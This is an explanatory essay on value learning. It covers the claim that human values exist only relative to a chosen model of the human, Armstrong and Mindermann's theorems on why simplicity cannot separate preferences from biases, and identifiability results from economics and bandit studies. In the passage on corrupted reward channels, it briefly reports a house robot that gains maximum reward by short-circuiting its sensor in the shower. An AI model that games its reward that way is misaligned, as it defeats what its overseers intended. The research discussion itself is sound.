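# Human values defined relative to a chosen model of the human

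## What does it mean to define a person's values relative to a model?

*Value learning* is the problem of getting an AI system to infer what people value and act on it. Some people working on this problem think that a person has values only relative to a *model of the human*, a description of which parts of the person pursue goals, which parts distort that pursuit, and which are random. If they are right, two observers can agree about everything a person does and still attribute different values to that person without either being mistaken.

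Charlie Steiner's five-essay sequence *Reducing Goodhart* (2021) gives the example of a reluctant addict. One can describe the addict as wanting heroin or as not wanting it, and the two descriptions can agree on every observation.

### Three models of one addict

Suppose an addict injects heroin whenever a craving comes on. Between cravings, the addict pours the drug away, books a place at a clinic and tells friends about wanting to quit. Occasionally the addict skips a dose for no apparent reason. Here are three models that fit all of this behavior. In the override model, craving overrides what the addict wants. In the pressure model, the addict wants the drug and other people get in the way. In the switch model, the addict's wants change with the craving.

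| Model | Agent (pursues goals) | Bias (distorts the pursuit) | Noise (random) | What the addict values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The planning that goes on between cravings | The craving | The skipped doses | A life without heroin |
| Pressure | The pursuit of the drug | Shame and social pressure, which lead to the clinic bookings and the talk of quitting | The skipped doses | Heroin |
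| Switch | The whole person | None | The skipped doses | Heroin during a craving, abstinence between cravings |

The pattern comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), which uses the example of a machine with no psychology, called H. H's full algorithm is to press button B(0) repeatedly, switch to B(1) if an outside observer presses a third button, X, switch back if the observer presses X again, and shut off after a large number of turns.

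There are at least three ways to read what H wants. H may want B(0) pressed, and X overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might override a person. H may want B(1) pressed, and X frees it, as one might free somebody from annoying social obligations. Or X may change which button gives H pleasure, in which case H acts rationally throughout. Each reading sounds natural once Armstrong has attached a story to X, but the stories are not part of the algorithm, so someone who knows the algorithm completely could still choose any of the three.

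### Why bias is harder to handle than noise

Bias and noise both make behaviour an imperfect guide to goals, but noise does far less harm because it averages out. Armstrong illustrates the difference in *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* (2017) with a simplified person who values a cordless keyboard at $25. When asked for a price, this person gives answers that scatter around $25 with a standard deviation of $5, so averaging enough answers recovers the $25.

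Now an experimenter first asks for the last two digits of the person's social security number. Psychologists have found that an irrelevant number like this shifts later estimates towards it, an effect they call anchoring. In Armstrong's version, the stated price becomes three quarters of $25 plus one quarter of the two digits, with the same scatter as before. Digits of 80 give an average price of $38.75, and digits of 10 give $21.25. Over many trials, with digits that average about 50, the mean settles at $31.25, and more trials don't remove the extra $6.25.

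The model of the human has to account for that gap. One account is that the keyboard is worth $25 to the person, but anchoring distorts their judgement. The other is that the person judges perfectly well, apart from the scatter, but has a peculiar taste, so that the keyboard really is worth more to them after they have thought of a high number. The second account fits the prices exactly as well as the first, though hardly anyone would believe it. We can't rule it out by assuming that people never have complicated tastes because, as Armstrong points out, they do in cooking and music.

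### Policies, reward functions and planners

Value learning became a research problem because people are bad at writing down what they want. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan recalls worrying about a robot that is told to clean up a room and finds a beautifully built house of cards there. The instruction doesn't tell the robot whether to clear away the cards. Researchers used to pretend that they could write down the robot's goal in full. Dragan describes a shift towards systems that learn the goal from human feedback.

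The vocabulary for this kind of learning comes largely from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). A *policy*, π, is a rule for what a person does in every situation. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number, between −1 and 1 in that paper, to each combination of situation and action. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all bias, error and noise. A *decomposition* of a policy is a pair (p, R) that produces it, so that p(R) = π.

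We can use the addict as a small worked example if we leave out the skipped doses. There are two situations, craving and calm, and two actions, using heroin and abstaining. The addict's policy is to use when craving and abstain when calm.

In the override model, R assigns 1 to abstaining and 0 to using in both situations, and the planner picks the better-rewarded action when calm and the worse one during a craving. In the pressure model, R assigns 1 to using and 0 to abstaining in both situations, and the planner picks the better action during a craving and the worse one when calm. In the switch model, R assigns 1 to using during a craving and to abstaining when calm, and 0 otherwise, and the planner always picks the better action. All three pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy, which is to use during a craving and abstain when calm.

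### The thesis

The thesis is that the values V an observer infers are a function of both the data D about a person and the model M of the human: V = f(D, M). Once M is fixed, the data determine the values, so somebody who adopts the override model and concludes that this addict wants heroin has made an error. Changing M can still change V, even when the data stay the same.

Steiner's thesis goes further than the observation that every inference in science relies on some model. A geologist who dates a rock assumes a rate of radioactive decay, but also supposes that the rock has one true age and that some assumptions about decay are correct. Steiner makes no such supposition about values. In the closing essay of the sequence, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner writes that several first-person stories about what someone wants can all fit the facts and be acceptable models of the same physical system.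 Even the exact state of a person's brain might leave room for different inferences about what that person wants.

Inferring a person's values therefore requires a premise about what counts as a value or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, and they proved that a general preference for simple explanations cannot replace it. They also observe that people judge one another to be irrational all the time and that these judgements often agree. They take this to mean that humans share normative assumptions, which would explain why people rarely notice that they are choosing a model.

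Steiner lists five things that anyone inferring a person's preferences has to settle, and only some of them involve the sorting into agent, bias and noise. One is which atoms belong to the person, and whether they include the heroin in the addict's blood. Another is the state of the environment, since a day without heroin is evidence of restraint only if the addict could have got some. A third is which actions count as available. Some physically possible series of movements by Steiner would presumably lead to a cure for cancer, but failing to perform them does not mean Steiner prefers cancer.

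The observer also needs a method for deriving preferences from the physical system, including how much weight to give speech relative to action. Because people contradict themselves, the method must include a rule for resolving contradictions. The addict says one thing at the clinic and another on the street, and the observer could trust the calmer statement, the more frequent one or the latest.

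Finally, preferences have to extend to cases the person has never met. Imagine that a chemist invents a form of heroin that is neither harmful nor addictive. We can't tell from the story above whether the addict of the override model wanted to avoid heroin itself or only its effects. Armstrong later made this kind of extension a separate research programme. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he contrasts easy extensions (a car in a slightly different colour is still a car) with cases where the description of the world changes so deeply that it is unclear how to carry the old concept over.

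### What the thesis does not claim

The thesis concerns one person at one time, not differences between cultures. It could be true even if everyone behaved identically.

Defining a person's values relative to a model is compatible with saying that people want things. Armstrong opens a 2017 essay with the words "Humans have no values", but almost immediately adds the qualification that this holds unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. Steiner is comfortable with ordinary talk of wanting. In one of Steiner's examples, dolphin trainers gave their animals a fish for each piece of rubbish brought out of the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. The trainers wanted a clean pool, and almost any sensible model of them includes that want, so nobody notices that a model is involved.

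The thesis is most easily confused with the claim that people have definite values that are very hard to discover. Someone who believes that claim treats the three models of the addict as rival hypotheses, gives each a probability and expects at most one to be true. In Steiner's view, the models are not rivals for the truth, and an observer who has to combine them need not weight them by how likely each is to be correct. The five choices do not settle which position is right. A reader could accept that all five are unavoidable but reply that they show only how difficult the inference is, and that there is still a best description of what the person wants.

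### Where the idea came from

Armstrong published the essay on the machine H in October 2017, while working at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. The essay on bias and noise followed on 31 October, along with one on regret as a source of normative assumptions, and an essay on answers, emotions and narratives came out on 3 November. The paper with Sören Mindermann appeared in December. When NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it the next year, FHI described its subject as a system that has to learn a person's values and biases at the same time. Armstrong then turned to synthesising one person's preferences into a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome, and explained this research agenda on a Future of Life Institute podcast.

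Steiner reached the subject through Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure tends to break its link with what it was meant to measure. Steiner first planned to write about AI designs that escape the law, but dropped the plan after deciding that the usual statement of the problem assumes a fixed set of true values, which people do not have. The first four essays of the sequence appeared between 26 August and 2 November 2021, according to LessWrong's index page *Goodhart's Law*, and Steiner announced a thorough rewrite on 20 August 2022. In the comments under the last essay, Steiner credits Armstrong with several of the main ideas, including that human preferences are under-defined and that it is all right to pick a way of filling them in that seems good to us. Steiner puts less emphasis than Armstrong does on building imperfect models with the tools at hand, and more on finding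 methods that could learn the whole structure of such models.

### Why the choice of model matters in practice

Having a system copy what people do might avoid the need to define their values, but a system that copied the addict's policy would take heroin whenever a craving came on. Armstrong and Mindermann give more general reasons for learning a reward function instead: the system may have to outperform the human, work in environments the human never faced, or be open to inspection.

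Learning a person's reward function requires a model of that person, even if no one has thought about which model to use. The usual methods assume that people always choose the best available action, or that they usually do and otherwise err at random. Neither version allows for systematic bias, so a system built on this assumption would count each time an addict injects heroin as further evidence that the addict wants it.

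Recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see next on a website, raise the same difficulty without any heroin. An hour of scrolling at two in the morning may show what somebody enjoys, or it may be exactly what they would like help in stopping. In an article that CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) summarises, Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani argue that watching people's choices cannot reveal what they want or what is best for them. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.)

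The choice of model matters more when the system is more powerful. An assistant that acts on the override model could keep all heroin out of reach, so that the addict abstains in both situations. This outcome scores 1 in each situation under the override model's reward function, the highest score available, and 0 in each under the pressure model's, the lowest. It scores 1 under the switch model's reward function when the addict is calm and 0 during a craving.

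Whether a system is helping or manipulating someone also depends on the model of that person. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system manipulates or overrides people's preferences when it pushes them towards situations where their own policy serves their reward function very badly. An app that sets off an addict's cravings is therefore manipulative under the override model but harmless under the pressure model, where the manipulator is whoever keeps the addict calm.

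## Does the simplest explanation of behaviour reveal what a person values?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. The three models of the addict fit the same behaviour, but one may be simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann studied whether simplicity can settle which model of a person to use. They proved that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are always close to the simplest, and that simplicity can barely distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite. They also argued, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is not among the simplest.

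### Knowing everything a person would do

Paul Christiano posed the underlying problem earlier, in the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Christiano starts from a plan for a helpful AI system, which would observe what the user says and does, infer what the user prefers, and then try to make the world better by that standard. To isolate the inference step, Christiano grants the system unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must then find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

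Making the model of a person more accurate doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the person's mistakes too. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of human error to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano doubts that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Crude error models may be enough for driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally, but Christiano doesn't expect them to be enough for designing a city or running a company.

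Armstrong and Mindermann make the same generous assumption about data. In their set-up, a person faces a finite number of situations with a finite number of actions in each, and the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly. The observer must still choose among the decompositions of π, which are the pairs of a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *compatible* with the policy.

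### Two drinks and four explanations

Suppose a customer visits a bar every Monday and Friday, and the bar serves only juice and beer. The customer's whole policy is to order juice on Mondays and beer on Fridays.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. We can therefore suppose that the customer loves beer on Mondays and hates it on Fridays, pair those preferences with a planner whose output doesn't depend on them, and still predict every order correctly. The policy rules out many pairs of planner and reward function, but every reward function remains possible.

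A planner that ignores what the person wants seems contrived, so one would expect a preference for simple explanations to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore examine three absurd pairs of this kind, which they call degenerate. The table compares them with a sensible pair, in which the customer prefers juice on both days but gives in to temptation on Fridays.

| Explanation | Juice, Monday | Beer, Monday | Juice, Friday | Beer, Friday | How the planner chooses |
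|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and returns juice on Monday, beer on Friday |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the drink with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the drink with the lower reward |
| Temptation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Adds 0.7 to beer on Friday, then picks the higher total |

In the greedy pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the customer does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair negates both that reward function and the planner, so the customer reliably does what they most want to avoid. In the temptation pair, juice scores 0.6 and beer 0.2 on Monday, while on Friday beer scores 0.9 and juice 0.6. All four pairs predict juice every Monday and beer every Friday.

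How to help the customer depends on which pair is accepted. An assistant that orders on the customer's behalf would choose juice on both days if it accepted the temptation pair. Under the greedy pair it would leave the orders alone, and under the anti-greedy pair it would swap them, ordering beer on Monday and juice on Friday. Under the indifferent pair, any order would do equally well.

### How badly an assistant could go wrong

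The standard measure of such failures is *regret*, the most reward anyone could have obtained minus the reward the assistant obtained. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret over the two days is 4. This happens if one drink is worth 1 and the other −1 on each day, and the assistant always picks the worse one. Its total is then −2, when it could have been 2.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could incur. In the bar example, the largest possible regret is 4, so no assistant can guarantee a regret below 2. An assistant that tosses a coin for each drink has a worst-case expected regret of 2, while one that always orders juice could incur a regret of 4, because the customer may detest juice.

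The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. It picks the R with the largest gap D between the best and worst possible total rewards, so D is the largest possible regret. If the assistant's policy π earns a total reward of V(π) under R, its regret under R is best − V(π). Under −R the ranking of policies reverses, so its regret is V(π) − worst. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. By Theorem 1, both R and −R are compatible with everything the customer has ever done, so the observer can't rule out the one with the larger regret.

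Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proving the same bound for an agent that sees a possibly corrupted version of its true reward. One of their examples is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so that the sensor gives the maximum reading. If the true reward and the corruption can each be any function, then for every hypothesis there is another that replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption so that the robot sees the same readings. The robot therefore can't tell whether the shower reward is fake, or whether the reward for baking cakes is fake and the shower really is the best place to be. Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between what the agent sees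 and what is true.

An anonymous referee, whose report NeurIPS (2018) published, pointed out that the planner affects the reward function in the same way that the corruption affects the robot's readings, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to give the regret theorem less emphasis. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner proved a similar bound without allowing every reward function. He showed that if the set of candidate reward functions is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case, because no policy can serve both a typical reward function and its inverse.

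These results describe the worst case but don't show how likely it is. Anyone who finds the anti-greedy customer ridiculous can give that explanation a tiny probability and order accordingly. An observer can usually get around results of this type, which computer scientists call no-free-lunch theorems, by giving simple hypotheses more weight than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show that this remedy is unreliable here.

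### What the simplicity theorems prove

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object in a programming language L is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record outputs it. An observer can apply Occam's razor by giving each explanation a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity.

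We can turn any compatible pair into a degenerate pair in a few steps. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy π. If we then combine a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero, we get the indifferent pair. If we instead combine a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does with the planner that picks the highest reward, we get the greedy pair. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function turns the greedy pair into the anti-greedy one.

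None of these steps takes much code. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if each of the three conversions, and the double sign flip, adds at most c bits to the shortest program for a pair. They give reasons to expect ordinary languages to satisfy this for a modest c, but do not calculate c for any actual language.

Proposition 7 follows. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with the customer's policy. Converting it into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, so each of them is within c bits of the minimum, whatever the policy and however sophisticated the person.

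Proposition 8 concerns flipping the signs of both the planner p and the reward function R. The planner −p does with any reward function what p does with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the flipped pair predicts the same behaviour as the original. Flipping adds at most c bits of complexity, and flipping again restores the original pair, so the two pairs' complexities differ by at most c bits.

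Flipping the temptation pair gives a customer who values juice at −0.6 and beer at −0.2, and whose planner reverses the signs of these numbers before adding the pull of Friday. This customer also orders juice on Monday and beer on Friday. An assistant that maximises the flipped reward function will order beer on both days.

How much this matters depends on the size of c. Ten extra bits divide an explanation's prior weight by 1,024, so a degenerate pair could be within c bits of the simplest explanation and still have very little of the probability. A NeurIPS referee made the related objection that the constant in the submitted paper had to satisfy several conditions at once, could be large, and had no upper bound. Proposition 7 does not rule out a razor that favours the sensible pair over all three degenerate ones.

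Proposition 8 is harder to dismiss, because here a small constant makes the problem worse. If only a few bits separate a reward function from its negative, the choice between them may depend on how a programming language handles minus signs. Observing more behaviour can't correct the choice, since both pairs always predict the same behaviour.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the razor is worse than inconclusive, because it leads an observer to pass over a sensible pair. Their Conjecture 9 is that such a pair is not among the simplest compatible pairs. Their arguments for this are qualitative, and the main one is that a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks.

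To see the extra information, let B(s) be the reward of what the person does in situation s minus the highest reward available there. B is 0 on both days in the indifferent and greedy pairs, and −1 on both days in the anti-greedy pair. In the temptation pair, B is 0 on Monday and −0.4 on Friday, which shows that the Friday beer is a mistake and how large a mistake it is.

For a real person, B would cover every bias in every situation, marking anchoring as an error and paying extra for better chocolate as a taste. Any program for the sensible pair can be used to produce both the policy and B, so it must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the shortest program that outputs both. If B is still complex once the policy is known, the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

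The argument depends on B being complex. In a version dated January 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann assumed this and stated the result as a theorem. The referee objected that the assumption was strong and that the paper did not justify it, but was later convinced by their reply. The final version replaces the theorem with a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann had also pointed out that a simple way to get from the policy to B would undermine the argument. Nobody has found one, but that is only modest evidence that none exists, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

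A defender of Occam's razor can also argue that simplicity could favour the sensible pair when the policy covers all of a person's behaviour. With two drinks, a list of orders is the shortest description of the policy, and any story about temptation is extra. But a list of everything a human being would do in every situation would be astronomically long, so the shortest program for the policy must use whatever process generates the behaviour. If that process is a planner working on a reward function, the shortest way to write down the policy is to write down the sensible pair. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so it would consist of the sensible pair plus a wrapper and be slightly longer. B would add almost no length, since the program for the policy would already contain everything needed to compute it. This is consistent with Proposition 7.

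So the conjecture depends on what human beings are like. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano gives perhaps the best reason to side with Armstrong and Mindermann. Christiano describes human decisions as the output of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and denies that a person is a rational agent with some noise on top. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, Christiano's best guess is something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone wants. On this picture, the shortest program for a person's behaviour has many parts, none labelled "reward", and someone still has to decide which parts to serve and which to correct. The picture is plausible, but it is an empirical hypothesis about brains, which the theorems do not establish.

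### Does the argument prove too much?

Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they could also invent a degenerate pair. They could say that the universe began as an empty void and that the only law is that the exact history we observe then happens. Hardly anyone thinks such a pair discredits Occam's razor in physics, so it is fair to ask why the customer's degenerate pairs should discredit it in psychology.

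Armstrong's answer, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will favour general relativity over the angel theory. This does no harm, because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI system that maximises one may act very differently from a system that maximises the other. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong therefore distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour from doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

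The reply is good but not quite complete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had started differently. The degenerate law can't tell them, since it returns the same history every time. Physicists can observe the same laws in many experiments with different starting conditions, but nobody can give the customer's planner a different reward function and see what the customer orders. An observer sees only the one policy that the planner and reward function produce together, and never sees either of them alone.

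### Other languages and other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is exceptionally short, for instance by making temptation a built-in command. People arguably think in something like such a language. They recognise temptation at a glance, so the sensible explanation of the Friday beer feels simple to them, even though nobody can write that recognition in a few lines of code. But a designer who picks a language because it makes the sensible pair short has decided in advance what counts as a mistake, and so has built the normative assumption into the language.

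In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that another suggestion, penalising slow explanations as well as long ones, doesn't help. The indifferent pair runs the customer's policy only once, so it is about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair is slower because it has to run the policy once for each of the two drinks it compares. But the greedy planner can be about as fast if it may read the reward function's source code, since it can then detect that the code is just a wrapper around the policy and run the policy directly.

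Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function does not help either. A reward of zero is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and reward function to be roughly equal in complexity would exclude all three degenerate pairs. However, a hybrid that treats the customer as indifferent on Mondays and greedy on Fridays could still meet this requirement by spreading the complexity across both.

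Machine-learning engineers use a looser version of Occam's razor called regularisation, which penalises complicated models. In an introductory note to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every such penalty. Shah still takes the proof as a sign that these penalties would also fail to reveal what a person values.

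### Would richer data help?

The only data in the theorems is the policy, which covers everything the person would do or say in any situation. Suppose that on Saturday mornings the customer says, "I should have had juice." The remark is itself an action, so the indifferent planner can return it on Saturdays, and the greedy pair's reward function can give 1 for saying it. The observer can treat the remark as evidence about the customer's rewards, and so as support for the temptation pair, only by assuming that it reports those rewards.

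Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with a contestant at a spelling bee. Asked to spell "normative", the contestant says "N, O, A", then curses, blushes and looks at the floor. Any onlooker would assume that shame carries information about what people want, and so conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. The assumption needs some care, because nobody wants an AI system that tries to minimise shame.

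*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a small theorem about the limits of new data. Suppose two possible worlds generate exactly the same archive of observations about a person but call for different actions. For any procedure, the probabilities of picking the first action and of picking the second add up to at most one. The procedure therefore errs at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, and more samples from the same source don't change this. The theorem doesn't apply when the worlds would produce different archives, and new data can help in that case. Degenerate pairs are troublesome because we can rebuild them to match whatever behaviour we observe next.

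A more ambitious proposal is to seek the simplest explanation of a much larger body of facts, including other people's behaviour and the species' evolutionary history. A program that generates billions of people would be too long if it listed each person's actions separately, so it would presumably share machinery for things like craving and planning. That makes a structured explanation more likely, but the observer still wouldn't know which piece of shared machinery holds the values, and the double sign flip would add as little complexity as before. Facts about the brain might help, since two algorithms can produce the same actions by different internal steps. But as Armstrong and Mindermann note, the observer would first have to know what the internal symbols mean.

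### How many assumptions are enough?

Simplicity becomes useful again after the observer has made some normative assumptions. It is simpler to suppose that most episodes of shame mean roughly the same thing than to give each episode its own meaning, so one assumption can cover many cases.

People disagree about how many assumptions it would take. In the discussion under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, commenters proposed some obvious ones: that people are much better than chance at getting what they want, and that the planner is quick to compute. Another proposal was to test reward functions against everyday examples. Someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen makes a sandwich rather than stabbing themselves, so we can discard any reward function that prefers the stabbing.

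Armstrong replied that the degenerate pairs are easy to exclude by name, but a vast number of other reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. Adding examples until only the sensible one was left would amount to writing it by hand. The commenter who proposed the knife test thought that each test would remove many bad candidates and that a modest number of tests might be enough. They did not resolve this, partly because nobody had stated the tests precisely. Assumptions that seem obvious can also be false. If people's actions are making a dystopia more likely, a system that assumes they are good at getting what they want will infer that they want the dystopia.

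Researchers have inferred planners and rewards together when they considered only a few possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman on simulated diners who choose between vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. The method performed decently, but it considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even so, some of its results left two explanations open, such as that the diner chooses very noisily or that the diner doesn't foresee that a nearby doughnut shop will be tempting.

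Stronger assumptions about the planner let an observer infer more about what a person values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, the behaviour reveals the preferred action in each situation but generally not how the other actions compare. If the observer assumes that the learner's probability of picking an action grows exponentially with the action's value, the observer can bound the error in the inferred reward function. But to fit this assumption perfectly, a person would have to estimate the value of every action without error.

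## Can more observation or experiment separate values from biases?

More data can determine what a person wants if the observer assumes enough about how that person turns wants into actions. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Economists and computer scientists have worked out which assumptions make rewards identifiable and which experiments help.

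### Counting the unknowns

Economists infer preferences from sequences of choices using a method called dynamic discrete choice. Machine-learning researchers do much the same with inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that they use almost the same mathematics.

Both fields model a person as maximising current reward plus the discounted reward expected later. Behaviour depends on the reward function r, the person's beliefs p about where each action leads, and a discount factor β, the weight the person gives to the next period relative to this one. Real people don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so economists add random influences that the person feels but the observer can't see. Under the usual assumption about these influences, the probability of an action is proportional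 to e^Q, where Q is the action's total present and future value.

Suppose the customer at the bar now varies the order, sometimes choosing beer on Mondays and sometimes choosing juice on Fridays. An observer who watches for years learns two numbers, the chance of beer on a Monday and the chance of beer on a Friday. But the observer needs to find four unknown rewards, one for each drink on each day, and watching for longer only makes the two numbers more precise. In general, with |S| situations and |A| actions in each, the choice probabilities contain |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, while the reward function has |S||A| unknowns.

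Economists use assumptions to supply what the data can't determine. They usually fix the discount factor in advance. They assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They also treat the reward for one action in each situation as known, which leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as free numbers in the data. For example, in a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the reward for abandoning a story to zero.

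One can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis servers want only to win the game, and concluded that the servers play suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. Someone who assumed accurate beliefs would have had to explain the same serves by unusual preferences about how to serve.

### A perfect fit with wrong predictions

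Economists want to know people's rewards mainly to predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Gillingham and colleagues, for instance, estimated Danish drivers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then calculated what would happen under lower taxes. A wrong assumption can make such a prediction wrong even if the model fits past behaviour perfectly.

Consider a worker who spends nine evenings in ten at a language class. The class itself is 1 unit worse than an evening at home, but it improves the worker's chances of promotion, and that improvement is worth 3.2 units. Attending is therefore worth 2.2 units more than staying at home, which gives an attendance rate of 90%.

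Rawat and Rust point out that an economist can always fit such behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. Here that gives −0.1 for the class and −2.3 for home. The difference is again 2.2, so the fit is perfect, but it implies that the worker likes the class for its own sake and doesn't value the promotion.

If the employer stops promoting people for attending, attendance would fall to 27% under the true rewards but stay at 90% under the logarithmic ones. The two sets of rewards also have different implications for welfare. If the employer promotes everyone and cancels the class, the worker gains under the true rewards, but under the logarithmic ones loses an evening out that they especially enjoy.

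The logarithmic rewards belong to an infinite family. Choose any number h(s) for each situation s, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s).

Each action now receives a bonus for the situation it leads to and a penalty for the situation it starts from. Over time the bonuses and penalties cancel, except for the first penalty, which no action can change. All these reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour. But the cancellation depends on the transition probabilities p, so the reward functions can produce different behaviour when a policy changes what actions lead to.

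The two accounts give the same predictions when a policy changes only the rewards, by a known amount. If the class charges a fee worth 0.5 one evening, the worker's chance of attending falls to 85% under both accounts, and the worker is worse off by the same amount. Rawat and Rust cite proofs by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues that some predictions about new policies are identifiable even though the rewards are not. In practice, Todd and Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

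An experimenter can also change the consequences. Watching the worker with and without the prospect of promotion would show how much of the attendance is due to the class itself. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different consequences determines the rewards up to a constant.

Their proof assumes that the person's rewards are the same in both environments. That is easy to believe for a worker and a promotion scheme, but harder for an addict who moves from the street into a clinic, because the move may change what the addict wants as well as what the addict can get. The switch model, in which the addict's wants change with the craving, implies that they will change if the clinic reduces cravings.

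### A biased user and an unbiased user who act alike

The people in these economic models maximise reward without error, given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who misperceives how well things turn out.

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the user chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. Before each choice, the user draws one plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, makes the user occasionally try options whose success rates they are unsure of. An AI system sees the choices but not the outcomes.

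Two numbers describe what Biechy and colleagues call a static bias. The user registers a success as a success with probability u, and registers a failure as a success with probability v. An unbiased user has u = 1 and v = 0. To a biased user, an option with true success rate μ seems to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

For a user with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, an option with a true success rate of 0.8 seems to succeed at the rate 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while an option with a true success rate of 0.4 seems to succeed at the rate 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. The user therefore comes to favour the worse option. The ranking reverses whenever v is larger than u.

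An unbiased user whose two options really succeed at rates of 0.32 and 0.56 also comes to favour the second option, and is right to. Theorem 4.3 of the paper shows that if the two users start with the same beliefs, every possible sequence of choices has the same probability for both.

The proof compares the two users one choice at a time. They begin with the same beliefs, so their first choices have the same probabilities. Whichever option they pick, both register a success with the same probability ν, so they are equally likely to arrive at any given set of new beliefs. Their second choices therefore have the same probabilities, and so do all later choices. An assistant that chooses for the user should pick the first option for one of them and the second option for the other, but it can't tell from their choices which user it has.

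Biechy and colleagues also simulated 10,000 histories of each type of user, up to 800 choices long, and trained standard classifiers to tell the two types apart. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, as the theorem predicts. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 48.8% and 50.7% on shorter histories. A more capable model would do no better, because the theorem covers every method that uses choices alone.

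Waiting doesn't help either if a user's bias is static, because the user goes on misperceiving outcomes and may become steadily more confident in the wrong option. By contrast, a viewer in one example from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers and makes fewer mistakes as time passes, so an observer can rely more on the later choices.

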